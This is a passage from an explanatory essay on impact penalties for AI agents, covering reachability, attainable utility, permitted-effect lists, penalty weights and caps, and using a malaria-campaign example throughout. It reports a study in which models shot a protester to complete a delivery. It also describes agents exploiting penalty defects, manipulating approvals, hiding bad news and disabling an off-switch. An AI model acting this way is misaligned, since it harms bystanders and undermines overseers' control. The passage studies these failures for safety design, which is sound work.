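If D is that maximum, the nets-and-medicine plan scores 90 − λD and the organism scores 100 − λD, so the penalty cancels out when the agent compares them, just as it did with unreachability. Arbital concludes that the agent would behave as if it had no penalty, while Lindner and colleagues conclude that it would tend to do nothing. Either can happen, depending on λ.

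Arbital also describes how an agent could exploit this defect deliberately. If a butterfly's wings already rearrange the whole atmosphere, the agent incurs no extra penalty for arranging it into a hurricane where one would be useful. The defect could also stay hidden during training. An agent with a simple model of the world sees few connections between its actions and everything else, so the penalty appears to work. A more capable successor realises that every action affects everything, and the penalty no longer guides its choices.

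Lindner and colleagues agree that the problem is worse for agents that predict better. Making the agent predict less well wouldn't help, because it needs good predictions to avoid side effects. Using coarser variables helps only partly, since a change in the weather affects those too. How much this matters depends on which actions have chaotic effects. An agent can still do most jobs if it incurs a huge penalty for firing a weapon, but it is useless if it incurs one whenever it moves.

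Lindner and colleagues prefer a remedy from Armstrong and Levinstein, which is to compare probabilities instead of single histories. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because he had apricots and not biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. If we compare this history with the one in which he had biscuits, the AI has changed the government. But if nobody could have predicted the effect of the apricots, Alice's chances were the same with either breakfast, so the AI's impact is close to zero when we compare probabilities.

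The same applies to the lorry. If the chance of a damaging storm next year is 3% whether or not the agent delivers nets, the difference is zero. If the agent steers the weather and raises the chance to 90%, the difference is 87 percentage points.

One objection, raised on Arbital, is that this confuses what the agent knows with what happens, and so might allow the agent to release a poison as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. The choice of variables can partly answer this. A poison that adds one chance in 100,000 to each resident's risk barely changes any individual's prospects, but in a large population it changes the expected number of deaths, which could be one of the variables. The agent's ignorance is harder to deal with. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the two probabilities are closer together when the AI predicts poorly, which they count as an advantage because it separates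 accidental effects from deliberate ones. But an agent that had never studied how its organism spreads might then assign a lower penalty to releasing it than an agent that had.

For a large request, measuring changes in probabilities removes only random variation. The authority asked for the campaign because it would predictably reduce malaria deaths, so that reduction still counts in full as a change.

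### The chemical plant

Even in a perfectly predictable world, measuring changes by size can rank plans in the wrong order. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and earns reward in proportion to output. The plant can make its product through various reactions, some of them unknown, and each leaves different waste. To protect the surroundings, the designer subtracts a penalty for the mass of waste released, compared with a plant that isn't running. Some of the possible waste, such as oxygen, is harmless, and some is toxic.

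Suppose two reactions both earn 100, but one releases 20 tonnes of oxygen and the other releases 5 tonnes of poison. They score 100 − 20λ and 100 − 5λ, so the agent chooses the poisonous reaction for any λ between 0 and 20, and raising λ widens the gap between the scores. When λ reaches 20, the agent shuts the plant. If the oxygen reaction earned 110, the agent would choose it when λ was below 0.67, but only because it earned more. λ multiplies the total mass of waste, so no setting can make a tonne of poison count for more than a tonne of oxygen.

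The designer could weight each kind of waste by how harmful it is, which requires a value judgement. But some of the reactions are unknown, so nobody can write down all the weights in advance. Lindner and colleagues add that a size-based penalty discourages welcome surprises. If an agent discovered a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its job, the penalty would give the agent a reason not to use it.

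### Impact as a change in what people can get

Alex Turner, the first author of *Conservative Agency*, came to think that researchers were measuring the wrong thing. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), one of a series of illustrated forum posts, he argued that people feel an impact when they change their beliefs about how well they can get what they want, and that impact isn't primarily about changes to the physical world.

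In the discussion of *Attainable Utility Theory*, another post in the series, a reader described a taxi driver who doesn't mind where he goes. A passenger's choice of destination changes everything the driver does for the next hour. Turner replied that the choice has no impact on the driver in Turner's sense, because the driver can still get what he wants just as well as before. A reader of *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* gave another example, a pile of money that moves from the Moon to Alpha Centauri when nobody could have spent it in either place.

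This account classifies the chemical plant's effects correctly, because the poison limits what people can do and the oxygen doesn't. It also correctly counts a cure for malaria as a large impact, since a cure changes people's lives a lot. But suppose that ending malaria raises people's average ability to get what they want from 50 to 60 on a scale of 100. If the designer penalizes changes by their size, the cure gets the same penalty as a disaster that lowers everyone from 50 to 40.

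Counting only losses avoids this. Suppose the 50 units of wanted change in the malaria example are all gains for people and all the other change is a loss. With inaction from the start as the baseline, nets and medicine then scores 90 − 5λ, the organism 100 − 60λ, and cure and cancel 90 − 10λ. Nets and medicine scores highest for any λ between 0.18 and 18, and the agent no longer has a reason to cancel the benefits, because they add nothing to its penalty. In a real district, some people would lose from the cure itself, such as those who sell malaria drugs.

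But the agent has to know what people want to use such a measure. A reader of *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* objected that an agent without this knowledge would either do nothing or make a lot of mistakes. Another thought the requirement was less demanding than it sounds, because a slightly wrong goal probably does less damage when the agent uses it to measure impact than when the agent tries to maximise it. Turner replied that his theory describes why things matter to people and is not yet a design.

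The same discussion raised a problem with relying on people's beliefs. A driver who realises he is heading for a cliff will lower his estimate of what he can get, so an agent that wants to keep that estimate steady has a reason to distract him before he notices. Similarly, an agent working on malaria could keep its measured impact low by hiding the news that a drug had stopped working.

*Conservative Agency* avoids both difficulties by measuring the agent's own ability to pursue its auxiliary goals, which requires no model of what anyone else wants or believes. But a cure's benefits to the people in the district then affect the score only if those benefits also change what the agent can do.

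## Listing the effects the agent may cause

Most deviation measures count a cured patient as a change, so they penalize the agent for the result the health authority requested. A designer can avoid this with a permitted-effects list, also called a whitelist, which names the kinds of change that carry no penalty for a particular task. The penalty still applies to every other change. For the malaria campaign, the list might include lower death rates and a growing population.

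### How an agent uses the list

In 2018, a year before *Conservative Agency*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, described a version of this in *Worrying about the Vase*. The agent divides what it sees into objects and keeps a set of probabilities for what kind of thing each object is. It watches examples of acceptable behaviour, such as videos, and adds the changes it sees to its list of allowed changes. It then incurs a penalty whenever its own actions shift probability from one kind of thing to another, unless that shift is on the list.

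Suppose the agent is 95% sure that an object is a vase and 5% sure that it is a heap of shards. After the agent bumps into the table, it is 5% sure that the object is a vase and 95% sure that it is shards. A probability of 0.9 has moved from "vase" to "shards", so the penalty is 0.9λ. If the list included breaking vases, the penalty would be zero.

Each entry permits a change in only one direction, so the designer can allow the agent to mend a broken vase without allowing it to break an intact one. A simple distance measure treats the two changes alike. Omissions are also fairly safe, because if the designer forgets to list something harmless, the agent only misses an opportunity. With a list of forbidden changes, forgetting a harmful one leaves the agent free to cause it. Arbital warns that such a list is more likely to fail once the agent becomes able to affect new things.

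TurnTrout tried the method in 100 randomly generated gridworlds, where agents earned reward for reaching a goal square quickly and received no penalty for breaking objects. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases, while the agent with the list broke none at reasonable levels of noise in its simulated vision. This is an easy case because the agent doesn't need to change any objects to reach the square.

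The post also discusses a larger request, taken from Taylor and colleagues. An AI that builds a house for a homeless family shouldn't tear down nearby houses for materials, but it should be free to improve the family's social and economic position. An object-based list allows this because a family's position is not an object, so the agent incurs no penalty for improving it. It also incurs no penalty for erasing a hard drive with a strong magnet, because the drive is still a drive and the information on it is not an object.

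### Asking about the features that matter

Much of what a malaria campaign changes, such as death rates and incomes, isn't an object either. A more general description uses features, which are properties of the world that can take different values. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) sorts features into three groups. The agent may change free features, must never change locked ones, and doesn't yet know whether it may change the rest. It treats an unknown feature as locked until the principal says otherwise. The rule has no λ, so no reward can justify changing a locked feature.

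Under such a rule the agent may have only a slow plan, or none, unless it asks the principal to free some features. Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious for the principal, so Zhang and colleagues worked out which questions are worth asking.

In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Two other routes each require moving a box and opening a door, and a fourth goes around the boxes but also requires opening the door. The robot doesn't know whether it may dirty the carpet, move the boxes or open the door. It can ignore a third box and another door because its best route would never involve them, whichever of the other features it may change. The algorithm finds the relevant features by first planning as if every feature may be changed. It then locks the features that the best plan changes and plans again. In this example,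 it can skip 11 of the 16 combinations of the four relevant features.

The robot may interrupt the principal once, to ask about at most k features. Call the set it asks about Q, and let C be the set of features that the principal would in fact allow it to change. The value of the question, u(Q, C), is the value of the best plan that changes only free features and features in both Q and C. The greatest regret for Q is the most that the robot could lose by not having asked a better question:

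MR(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)]

Here Q′ is any other set of k relevant features. The robot asks the question with the smallest MR, so the criterion is called minimax regret.

Suppose the carpet route is worth 10, the routes past the first and second box are worth 8 and 7, the route that needs only the door is worth 5, and a long detour that changes nothing uncertain is worth 0. The robot may ask about two features. If it asks about the carpet and the door, the worst case is that the carpet is locked but the first box and the door are free. The robot then takes the route worth 5 when a better question would have led to the one worth 8, so its greatest regret is 3. If it asks about the first box and the door, it may take the detour when the carpet was free, for a regret of 10. Every other pair has a greatest regret of at least 8, so the robot asks about the carpet and the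 door.

Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, any of which the principal might want kept clean. Their algorithm always found a question with the smallest possible regret. So did an exhaustive search, but its computing time grew so quickly that they report it only for questions about one, two or three features. A greedy shortcut did about as well when the question covered few features and worse as it covered more, though the choice of method hardly mattered when the robot could ask about nearly everything. The algorithm's advantage was greatest with ten relevant features and a question about four of them.

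The robot in these trials always started with at least one safe route, but the malaria agent has none at the start because every plan that ends the disease changes death rates. A later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), deals with this situation by looking for the fewest questions that will either find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

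In the malaria example, suppose the plan using nets and medicine requires permission to change deaths and population, and the plan using the organism also requires permission to change wild insects. If the agent can ask about only one feature, it asks about deaths and population, because a yes raises its reward from 0 to 90. A further yes about insects would add only 10. The agent chooses questions by how much reward they could add and ignores harm, but this is safe as long as it changes only what the authority has permitted. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a crude method of choosing questions can't make the final plan unsafe.

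### Exempting every consequence, or only the named ones

A designer who uses a list with a penalty also has to decide whether to exempt everything that follows from the finished task or only the effects that the principal has named. Lawmakers who require environmental assessments face a similar choice about downstream effects.

In Arbital's pink car example, exempting every effect of the painted car exempts the self-copying machines in the paint as well as the owners' surprise. If the principal instead lists only people noticing and enjoying the colour as allowed effects, the machines still count as a side effect.

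The malaria plans show the same difference in numbers, with inaction from the start as the baseline.

| Plan | Task reward | Penalized change, every consequence exempt | Penalized change, only named effects exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nets and medicine | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Self-spreading organism | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Cure and cancel | 90 | 10 | 10 |

Once the third plan has ended malaria, the organism is loose in the district, so whatever it does next is a consequence of the finished task. If the designer exempts every such consequence, the third plan scores 100 at every λ. No other plan can score more than 90, even if the designer also exempts the disturbance caused by delivering the nets. The designer could narrow the exemption with the causal graph that Lindner and colleagues proposed, which separates the effects of the method from the effects of having no malaria.

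If the list exempts only the 50 welcome units, the plans get the same scores as when the penalty counted only people's losses, so the nets and medicine plan again scores highest for any λ between 0.18 and 18. With the same baseline but no list, that plan never scored highest.

However, permitting an effect doesn't protect it. At λ = 0.5, cure and cancel scores 85 and the other plan scores 87.5, only because the cancelling causes 5 more units of disturbance. If the agent could cancel the benefits without disturbing anything else, the plans would tie. The designer can widen the gap by using the stepwise baseline with a list that specifies the direction of each permitted change. Falling death rates then incur no penalty, but pushing them back up counts as a new, unlisted change. Cure and cancel now has 50 penalized units, 40 for reversing welcome changes and 10 for other disturbance, so it scores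 65 at the same λ.

Arbital also considers whether a designer could separate the owners' surprise from the spreading machines without listing permitted effects. Most ways of painting a car lead people to notice the colour, and only a few leave machines spreading through the neighbourhood. The agent could exempt the effects that usually follow from completing a task and penalize the rest. This would penalize releasing the organism, since most ways of ending malaria don't involve one. But if most malaria campaigns sprayed insecticide that ended up in rivers, the pollution would be exempt too. Arbital's own counterexample is a request to shut down a nuclear plant. People would want the agent to err on the side of preventing any release of radioactivity, rather than aim for the amount that a shutdown typically causes.

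Listing these effects may be easier than it seems. Arbital suggests that people might want to permit only a limited number of a task's further effects. Once the principal has allowed people to notice that they feel healthier, and the population to grow and use more resources, the agent could reasonably minimize all other effects.

### How lists go wrong

An entry can cover more than its author meant. Suppose the authority permits "fewer insects", thinking of mosquitoes around houses, but 50 of the organism's 60 units of other change are losses of other insects. Only 10 units are then penalized, so the organism scores 100 − 10λ and beats nets and medicine whenever λ is below 2. Before, λ had to be below 0.18. If the entry covered 55 units, the organism would have only 5 left, the same as nets and medicine, and would beat them at every λ.

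The meaning of an entry can also shift as the agent learns. TurnTrout describes an agent that is penalized for breaking up a tiled floor. If it later sees the floor as a collection of separate tiles, it can remove them one by one without changing what any object is. The agent may also miss slow changes, because it discounts small shifts in its beliefs as probable noise. It might therefore incur no penalty for an organism that took twenty years to displace the local insects, although TurnTrout expects a more advanced agent not to need the discount.

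Permitted changes can combine into a change that nobody would permit. In TurnTrout's scheme, an agent that may turn trees into timber and timber into ash may also turn trees into ash. The list also doesn't limit quantity, so the agent could do this to a whole forest.

Harm may also depend on a combination of effects. Zhang and colleagues mention a household where interior doors may stay open as long as the exterior doors are shut, presumably to keep in the cat mentioned elsewhere in their paper. A list that permits opening each door separately also permits opening them all. In the malaria district, the authority might accept either population growth or the draining of ponds, but the two together could leave people short of water. The designer can write conditions into the list, but Zhang and colleagues note that the agent may then have to plan for every relevant combination of values, which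 in the worst case means every possible state of the world.

In principle, a list handles effects that nobody foresaw, since anything unlisted counts as a side effect, but only if the agent's model of the world includes those effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) gives the example of an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its model doesn't represent this as a problem. The paper proposes that the agent learn from the user's feedback, or that someone alter the surroundings so that less can go wrong. Feedback works well when people can undo the damage, as with a dirty rug, but it would come too late if the agent had released an organism that nobody could recapture.

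Unforeseen benefits cause the opposite problem. If bed nets also reduced another mosquito-borne disease, and the authority hadn't listed that effect, the agent would have a reason to prevent it. TurnTrout worries that a fixed list could leave people stuck in a tolerable future when a better one was available, and suggests that the agent propose additions to it as it works.

An agent that proposes additions may try to influence the authority's answer. At λ = 0.5, the organism scores 70 and nets and medicine scores 87.5. If the authority permitted everything the organism does, the organism would score 100. An agent that considers this approval when planning can gain 12.5 by obtaining it, for example by presenting the organism favourably or asking at a busy moment. Arbital and TurnTrout both recommend that designers remove this incentive. TurnTrout would make the agent indifferent to whether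 people accept its proposal, and Arbital adds that the agent shouldn't seek out effects that people are likely to permit by mistake. Neither explains how to build such an agent. The problem doesn't arise in Zhang and colleagues' model, because the principal's answers are fixed facts that the agent can discover but not change.

The designer must still choose a baseline after listing the permitted effects. TurnTrout's agent also tries to stop unlisted changes that other people would cause. If the penalty is large compared with the reward, the agent's easiest option may be to lock every object away in protective storage before starting its task. One fix is to estimate how many times each unlisted change would have happened without the agent, and to penalize only the occurrences beyond that number.

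### Ranking effects for the principal's attention

If nobody can write a good list in advance, Arbital proposes a more modest use for the deviation measure. The agent sorts its plan's predicted effects by size and shows them to the people in charge, who decide which are acceptable. The measure no longer has to separate good changes from bad ones, but it must ensure that no large effect goes unreported. For the third malaria plan, the spread of the organism would be at or near the top.

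If the list is sorted by size, the principal may have to read past large, harmless effects to find a smaller, dangerous one. In the earlier chemical plant example, twenty tonnes of oxygen would appear above five tonnes of poison.

The comments on Arbital include a debate about how far that is. One commenter would skip the measure and train the agent to predict which changes people would call problematic. If the agent couldn't learn what makes a change important, it could at least learn what makes a change big. If 1% of big changes turned out to be important, it could treat every big change as having a 1% chance of being important. An agent that predicted poorly would flag many changes, but the commenter thought it could still behave well by being careful about all of them.

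Yudkowsky replied that people can check only a limited number of effects. Ten checkers who each do 4 detailed and 40 quick checks a day can check 440 effects a day. If the agent has noticed the catastrophic effect but ranked it 1,000th, nobody will look at it before the agent acts. Yudkowsky also expected any procedure strict enough to catch disasters to raise a huge number of false alarms. Part of the commenter's case is that learning has a better record than hand-written definitions. Yudkowsky worries that a learned category may fail in some unusual case when the agent gains new options, and that people who don't understand what it learned won't predict the failure.

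A ranking and a list can support each other. If the authority has already permitted lower death rates and a larger population, the agent can leave those effects off the list, so the checkers have more time for the rest.

### What companies tell their agents

AI companies have begun to address the same questions in written rules. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world now publish documents describing how their models should behave, but little independent guidance exists on how to write them.

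OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes something close to a permitted-effects list. For a complex task, the assistant and the user agree on a scope, which has an expiry time and covers the sub-goals the assistant may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable, and the points at which it must stop and ask. In one example, a user wants to book a business trip to London. The assistant proposes flights on certain dates, three nights in a hotel near Canary Wharf, a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and waits for confirmation. It may not go beyond the agreed scope even if that seems to be in the user's interest, and any agents it delegates to must follow the same limits.

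Within the scope, the assistant should keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones. OpenAI uses "side effect" broadly enough to include buying a ticket the user asked for. OpenAI also tells the assistant to minimize "bad surprises", lasting harms that the user may not have intended to allow. For instance, when a user asks for help clearing out old email, the assistant should offer to archive promotional messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions, because users may get used to approving everything.

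These rules suit tasks whose acceptable effects fit in a short message. A health authority could use them to agree on a budget and a deadline for ending malaria, but the list of "acceptable side effects" would have to cover deaths, births, incomes, insects and rivers.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. The company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimization in the new version means a model stays within fixed safety limits and considers the likely effects of its actions.

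Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the Model Spec and found that a user can now explicitly set aside the rule on side effects, which neither developers nor users could override before. Mowshowitz regretted the change, but reported an AI model's opinion that it makes little practical difference, given what users could already authorise. The change matters most for large requests, because a user can now waive the rule for an entire campaign. OpenAI also added a note that models should not get around a prohibition by delegating the work or acting indirectly.

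Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on character and virtue, while OpenAI's document consists mainly of rules for action. Mowshowitz thinks the revision has, if anything, widened this contrast.

Current models differ in how well they stay within a task. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) put five models in control of a simulated robot whose only job was to deliver a package. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs, which cleared the way, and then carried on with the delivery. In another scene, a man was beating a warehouse worker. The attack had nothing to do with the delivery, but Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

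## Setting the strength of the penalty

A list of permitted effects determines which changes carry a penalty, but the designer still has to choose λ, which sets how heavy the penalty is. In the malaria example with a list, every λ between 0.18 and 18 led to nets and medicine, so the designer could easily choose one that worked. But a designer working on a real district doesn't know where the safe range starts or ends, or whether it is wide.

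The usual procedure is to start with λ so high that the agent does nothing, and then lower it until the agent does the task. Turner and colleagues favour this order because it reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. Their gridworlds also had a natural starting point for λ. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The penalty for this loss was exactly λ, so finishing gave a net reward of 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finished.

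A health authority has no such landmark. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a designer who doesn't know the right value of λ doesn't know how fast to lower it either. The designer might lower λ a million times while the agent does nothing, then skip past the safe values to a dangerous one on the next step. The range of safe values may be much narrower than people tend to imagine.

Armstrong and Levinstein also doubted that a safe zone always exists. Once an AI has visibly done something, people may report and comment on it, and this alone could affect economic policy or the future development of AI. If all of that counts as impact, the AI can only do nothing or have a large impact.

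### How the agent skips the safe plan

Suppose the district's mosquitoes have become resistant to the insecticide on the nets. Nets and medicine no longer end malaria, and cure and cancel is no longer possible either, because it needs an equally clean way of ending the disease. The best safe plan left is to drain the mosquitoes' breeding pools. This prevents fewer than half of the cases, for a reward of 40, and causes 30 units of other change, such as drier fields, which the authority would accept. The organism still earns 100 and causes 60 units of other change. The wanted changes remain exempt, so the scores are as follows.

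| Plan | Score | λ = 2.5 | λ = 1.7 | λ = 1.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Draining pools | 40 − 30λ | −35 | −11 | −8 | 10 |
| Self-spreading organism | 100 − 60λ | −50 | −2 | 4 | 40 |

The agent releases the organism when λ is 1.6 and does nothing when λ is 1.7. The switch happens at 100/60, or about 1.67. Draining the pools scores better than doing nothing only when λ is below 1.33, and better than releasing the organism only when λ is above 2. No value of λ meets both conditions, so the agent never drains the pools, however finely the designer adjusts λ.

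The general condition is easy to derive. Let the safe plan earn a and cause p units of penalized change, and let the dangerous plan earn a larger reward b and cause a larger change q. The safe plan beats doing nothing when

λ < a/p

and it beats the dangerous plan when

λ > (b − a)/(q − p).

Some λ satisfies both only if (b − a)/(q − p) is less than a/p. Multiplying out gives pb − pa < aq − ap, and cancelling the common term leaves pb < aq, which is the same as

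a/p > b/q.

The safe plan therefore needs more reward per unit of change than the dangerous one. Draining yields 1.33 per unit, less than the organism's 1.67. Nets and medicine yielded 18, which is why the penalty worked so well in the earlier example.

*How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020) proves the rule behind these thresholds. The agent prefers a higher-impact plan to a lower-impact one when the extra reward per extra unit of impact exceeds λ. The post compares this to choosing between two jobs. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper round pays $45 for four. The round averages $11.25 an hour, but choosing it over the lawn adds only $25 for three more hours, so it is the better choice only if an hour of the worker's time is worth less than $8.33.

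A safe range can also exist but be too narrow to find. If draining earned 52, the agent would choose it for any λ between 1.6 and 1.73. A designer who started at 2 and went down in steps of 0.25 would see the agent do nothing at 1.75 and release the organism at 1.5. With steps of 0.1, the designer would have reached 1.7 and stopped there safely, but could not have known in advance to use that step size. Lindner and colleagues note that any fixed step size and other common tuning methods can fail in this way.

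Large requests seem especially prone to the problem because a partial result is often worth little. A half-built bridge carries no traffic, but its construction has already disturbed the riverbed. When most of the reward comes on completion, modest plans earn little reward per unit of change, and a drastic plan that completes the task may earn the most.

Turner and colleagues' off-switch test has a jump of this kind, because the agent could reach its goal only by disabling the switch. Without rollouts, it left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. A designer who lowered λ until the agent finished the task would have got an agent that disables its off-switch.

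### A cap on change

A designer can instead set a hard cap on the amount of change and let the agent choose the plan with the highest reward within it. A cap of 30 units rules out the organism, so the agent drains the pools, since a reward of 40 is better than 0. Any cap from 30 to just under 60 gives the same result.

A graph of reward against penalized change shows why the cap works here and the weight doesn't. A straight line from doing nothing to releasing the organism passes through a reward of 50 at 30 units. Draining the pools earns only 40 at that point, so it lies below the line, and no weight can make the agent choose it. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, describes the same defect. In its example, every penalty weight leads either to a solution that breaks the limit or to one that stays further inside it than necessary and performs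 worse. The malaria agent likewise either releases the organism, which breaks the limit, or does nothing, which stays too far inside it.

TurnTrout proved that a cap can select any plan that a weight can, but that a weight can't select every plan that a cap can. The post still focuses on weights, partly because loosening a weight tends to make catastrophic plans attractive later than loosening a cap does.

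A cap also gives the agent no reason to be careful below the limit. Suppose a gentler way of draining the pools earned 39 and caused only 5 units of other change. With a cap of 30, the agent would still choose the plan that earns 40, causing 25 more units of change for one more unit of reward. A weight of just 0.05 would reverse that choice, so a designer might reasonably combine a cap with a small weight.

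A commenter on TurnTrout's post preferred constraints for another reason. A weighted penalty could allow a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ if its utility were 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and such a plan would probably involve taking over the universe. TurnTrout replied that utility in the post can't exceed 1. When the reward has a maximum, a weight also imposes a cap on impact. If no malaria plan can earn more than 100, then no plan with more than 100/λ units of change can beat doing nothing. At λ = 2 the limit is 50 units, which rules out the organism. But draining the pools then scores −20, so the agent does nothing, even though draining them is well within the limit.

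The designer also has to specify how the cap applies when outcomes are uncertain. If it limits only the average change, the agent could toss a coin and release the organism on heads. The average change would be 30 units, which the cap allows, and the average reward would be 50, which is more than draining earns. The cap therefore has to limit the possible outcomes as well as the average. But almost any plan has a tiny chance of a very large effect, so someone must also decide which chances are small enough to ignore.

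Another way to avoid choosing a trade-off is to rank the agent's aims. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* combines five aims, including low impact and the task reward, with weights far enough apart to put the aims in a strict order of priority. If low impact always came before the task, the malaria agent would do nothing, because draining the pools causes some penalized change and inaction causes none.

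*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a ranking with thresholds that would avoid this. The agent goes through its aims in order and, for each one, keeps every action that is good enough. If no action is good enough, it keeps only the best one. With a threshold of 30 units of change, the malaria agent would keep both inaction and draining, and then choose draining for its reward. The thesis calls this version more controversial than a plain ranking because the threshold may be somewhat arbitrary.

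The cap of 30 units has the same weakness. It works because somebody compared the two plans, found only one acceptable, and set the limit between them. Krakovna and colleagues accept that constraints work well when people know exactly what the agent must avoid. In the malaria example, the agent's developers may understand what a unit of change is without knowing the district, while the authority knows the district but may have little idea what 30 units would look like there. The authority could ask to see typical plans of different sizes before setting the cap, but the cap would then only record its judgement of those plans.

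### What each way of choosing λ requires people to know

Researchers who keep a weighted penalty have chosen λ in several ways, some of which rely more than others on someone knowing which outcomes are good or bad.

The most demanding way to set the strength is to search over many values. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight strengths from 0.1 to 300 and chose among them using a performance function that the agent never saw. This function represents the designer's true preferences, including whether the agent did the task safely. Turner and colleagues also used a score hidden from their agents, which gave 1 point for finishing the task and subtracted 2 for a side effect. An agent that finished the task but caused the side effect scored −1, worse than an agent that did nothing.

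The same eight strengths would work well on the original malaria plans, since 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 all lead to nets and medicine. When draining is the only safe plan, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 lead to the organism, and the other five lead to inaction. If the hidden function ranks the organism below inaction, the search will settle on inaction. The authority then gets no campaign, but it learns that no strength on the list produces a good one.

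In a gridworld, the hidden function only has to check whether a vase is broken or a box is stuck in a corner. For a district, it would have to score everything the authority cares about, and a designer who had such a function could give it to the agent as its reward. People may find it easier to judge a result they can see than to write a rule beforehand. But to use those judgments, the designer needs a simulation good enough to show the result, because trying λ = 1 in the real district would release the organism.

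*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* uses a rule that requires much less knowledge. It needs a definition of when the task is done, but no information about side effects. The researchers tried eight strengths between 0.3 and 1,000 and chose the highest that still let the agent complete its task. Strength here is the weight on an extra reward for future tasks, and a higher value again means more caution. Agents that calculated this extra reward exactly had to earn the full task reward to count as completing the task, while agents that used a learned approximation needed only 90% of it.

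For a large request, that definition can determine which plan the agent chooses. With the original malaria plans, only the organism earns the full reward of 100. If the designer insists on all of it, λ has to be lowered to just under 0.18, and the agent releases the organism. Accepting 90% lets the designer stop just under 18, where the agent chooses nets and medicine instead. But when draining is the only safe plan, no definition makes the agent choose it. Even if the designer asks for a reward of only 40, the agent doesn't earn that much until λ is just under 1.67, and it does so by releasing the organism.

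Alex Turner's 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure* proposed gradually increasing the agent's impact budget, which is measured in a deliberately tiny unit. To set the unit, the designer builds a device that makes one paperclip when it receives a signal, and the agent estimates the impact of sending that signal. To guard against an unusually large estimate, the designer can use the smallest non-zero impact of 50 similar actions. The budget is a multiple of this unit. Any action whose impact exceeds the whole budget incurs a penalty greater than 1. The task utility can't exceed 1, so the agent never takes such an action. The designer starts with a small budget, raises it slowly and stops as soon as the agent is useful. A later post, *penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation*, reports experiments that support this as a safe way to find the right level.

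Measuring impact in a tiny unit solves the problem of where to start the impact allowance. In an example from TurnTrout's 2020 post, a team has proved that its acceptable plans are well separated from its catastrophic ones, and it plans to start with an allowance of 1. The proof shows only that catastrophes need an allowance some number of times larger than acceptable plans do, so an allowance of 1 could already be enough for a catastrophe. TurnTrout therefore recommends starting with the impact of making one paperclip.

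The same post has a test for whether a designer can raise the allowance safely. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a sufficient condition is

(I_cat / I_ok) · (u_high − u_low) > 1

where I_cat is the smallest impact of any catastrophic plan and I_ok is the largest impact of an acceptable one. The acceptable rewards run from u_low to u_high, leaving aside plans that earn no more than another plan with less impact. Suppose every catastrophe has at least 10 times the impact of any acceptable plan, and the acceptable rewards cover a range of 0.3. The product is 3, so catastrophes need an allowance at least three times as large as the one that produces an acceptable plan.

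The nets and medicine plan passes this test easily. The organism causes 12 times as much other change as this plan does, and the acceptable rewards run from just above 0 to 0.9, so the product is about 10.8. Draining the pools fails, because 2 × 0.4 is 0.8. To apply the test, the designer needs to know which plans would be catastrophic and roughly how large the smallest of them is, but doesn't need a list of every possible plan. TurnTrout admits that people will have to estimate the ratio informally, but considers this better than hoping that the penalty is severe enough.

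The gradual approach also depends on people knowing when to stop. *Towards a New Impact Measure* concedes that nobody knows which new plans a larger budget will allow until they try it, and reports an objection that the scheme invites abuse by greedy people. Turner saw no way to find the lowest workable and safe level automatically without relying on values. *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* warns that in a world where people can build powerful AI but can't align it, the first person to set the level too high "ends the game". A health authority could face a milder temptation to raise the level. If draining had prevented 40% of cases in one district, officials would be under pressure to allow the agent a little more impact in the next.

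λ can also serve as the price of a constraint. The designer first decides how much change is acceptable, and then looks for the price per unit of change at which an agent that maximises reward minus cost will stay within that limit. Mathematicians call this price a Lagrange multiplier. Lindner and colleagues suggest it as a way for designers to communicate constraints to an agent, and stating a limit may well come more naturally to an authority than stating a weight. The knowledge of good and bad outcomes goes into the limit.

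But sometimes no penalty strength makes the agent choose the intended plan. If draining earned a reward of 52, any penalty between 1.6 and 1.73 per unit of change would keep the agent at 30 units. With the actual reward of 40, the agent causes no change when the penalty per unit is above 1.67 and 60 units when it is below. A designer who raised the penalty after each simulated breach and lowered it after each period of inaction would keep switching the agent between those two plans. Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the strength automatically from the losses they observe, but someone must first define what counts as a loss.

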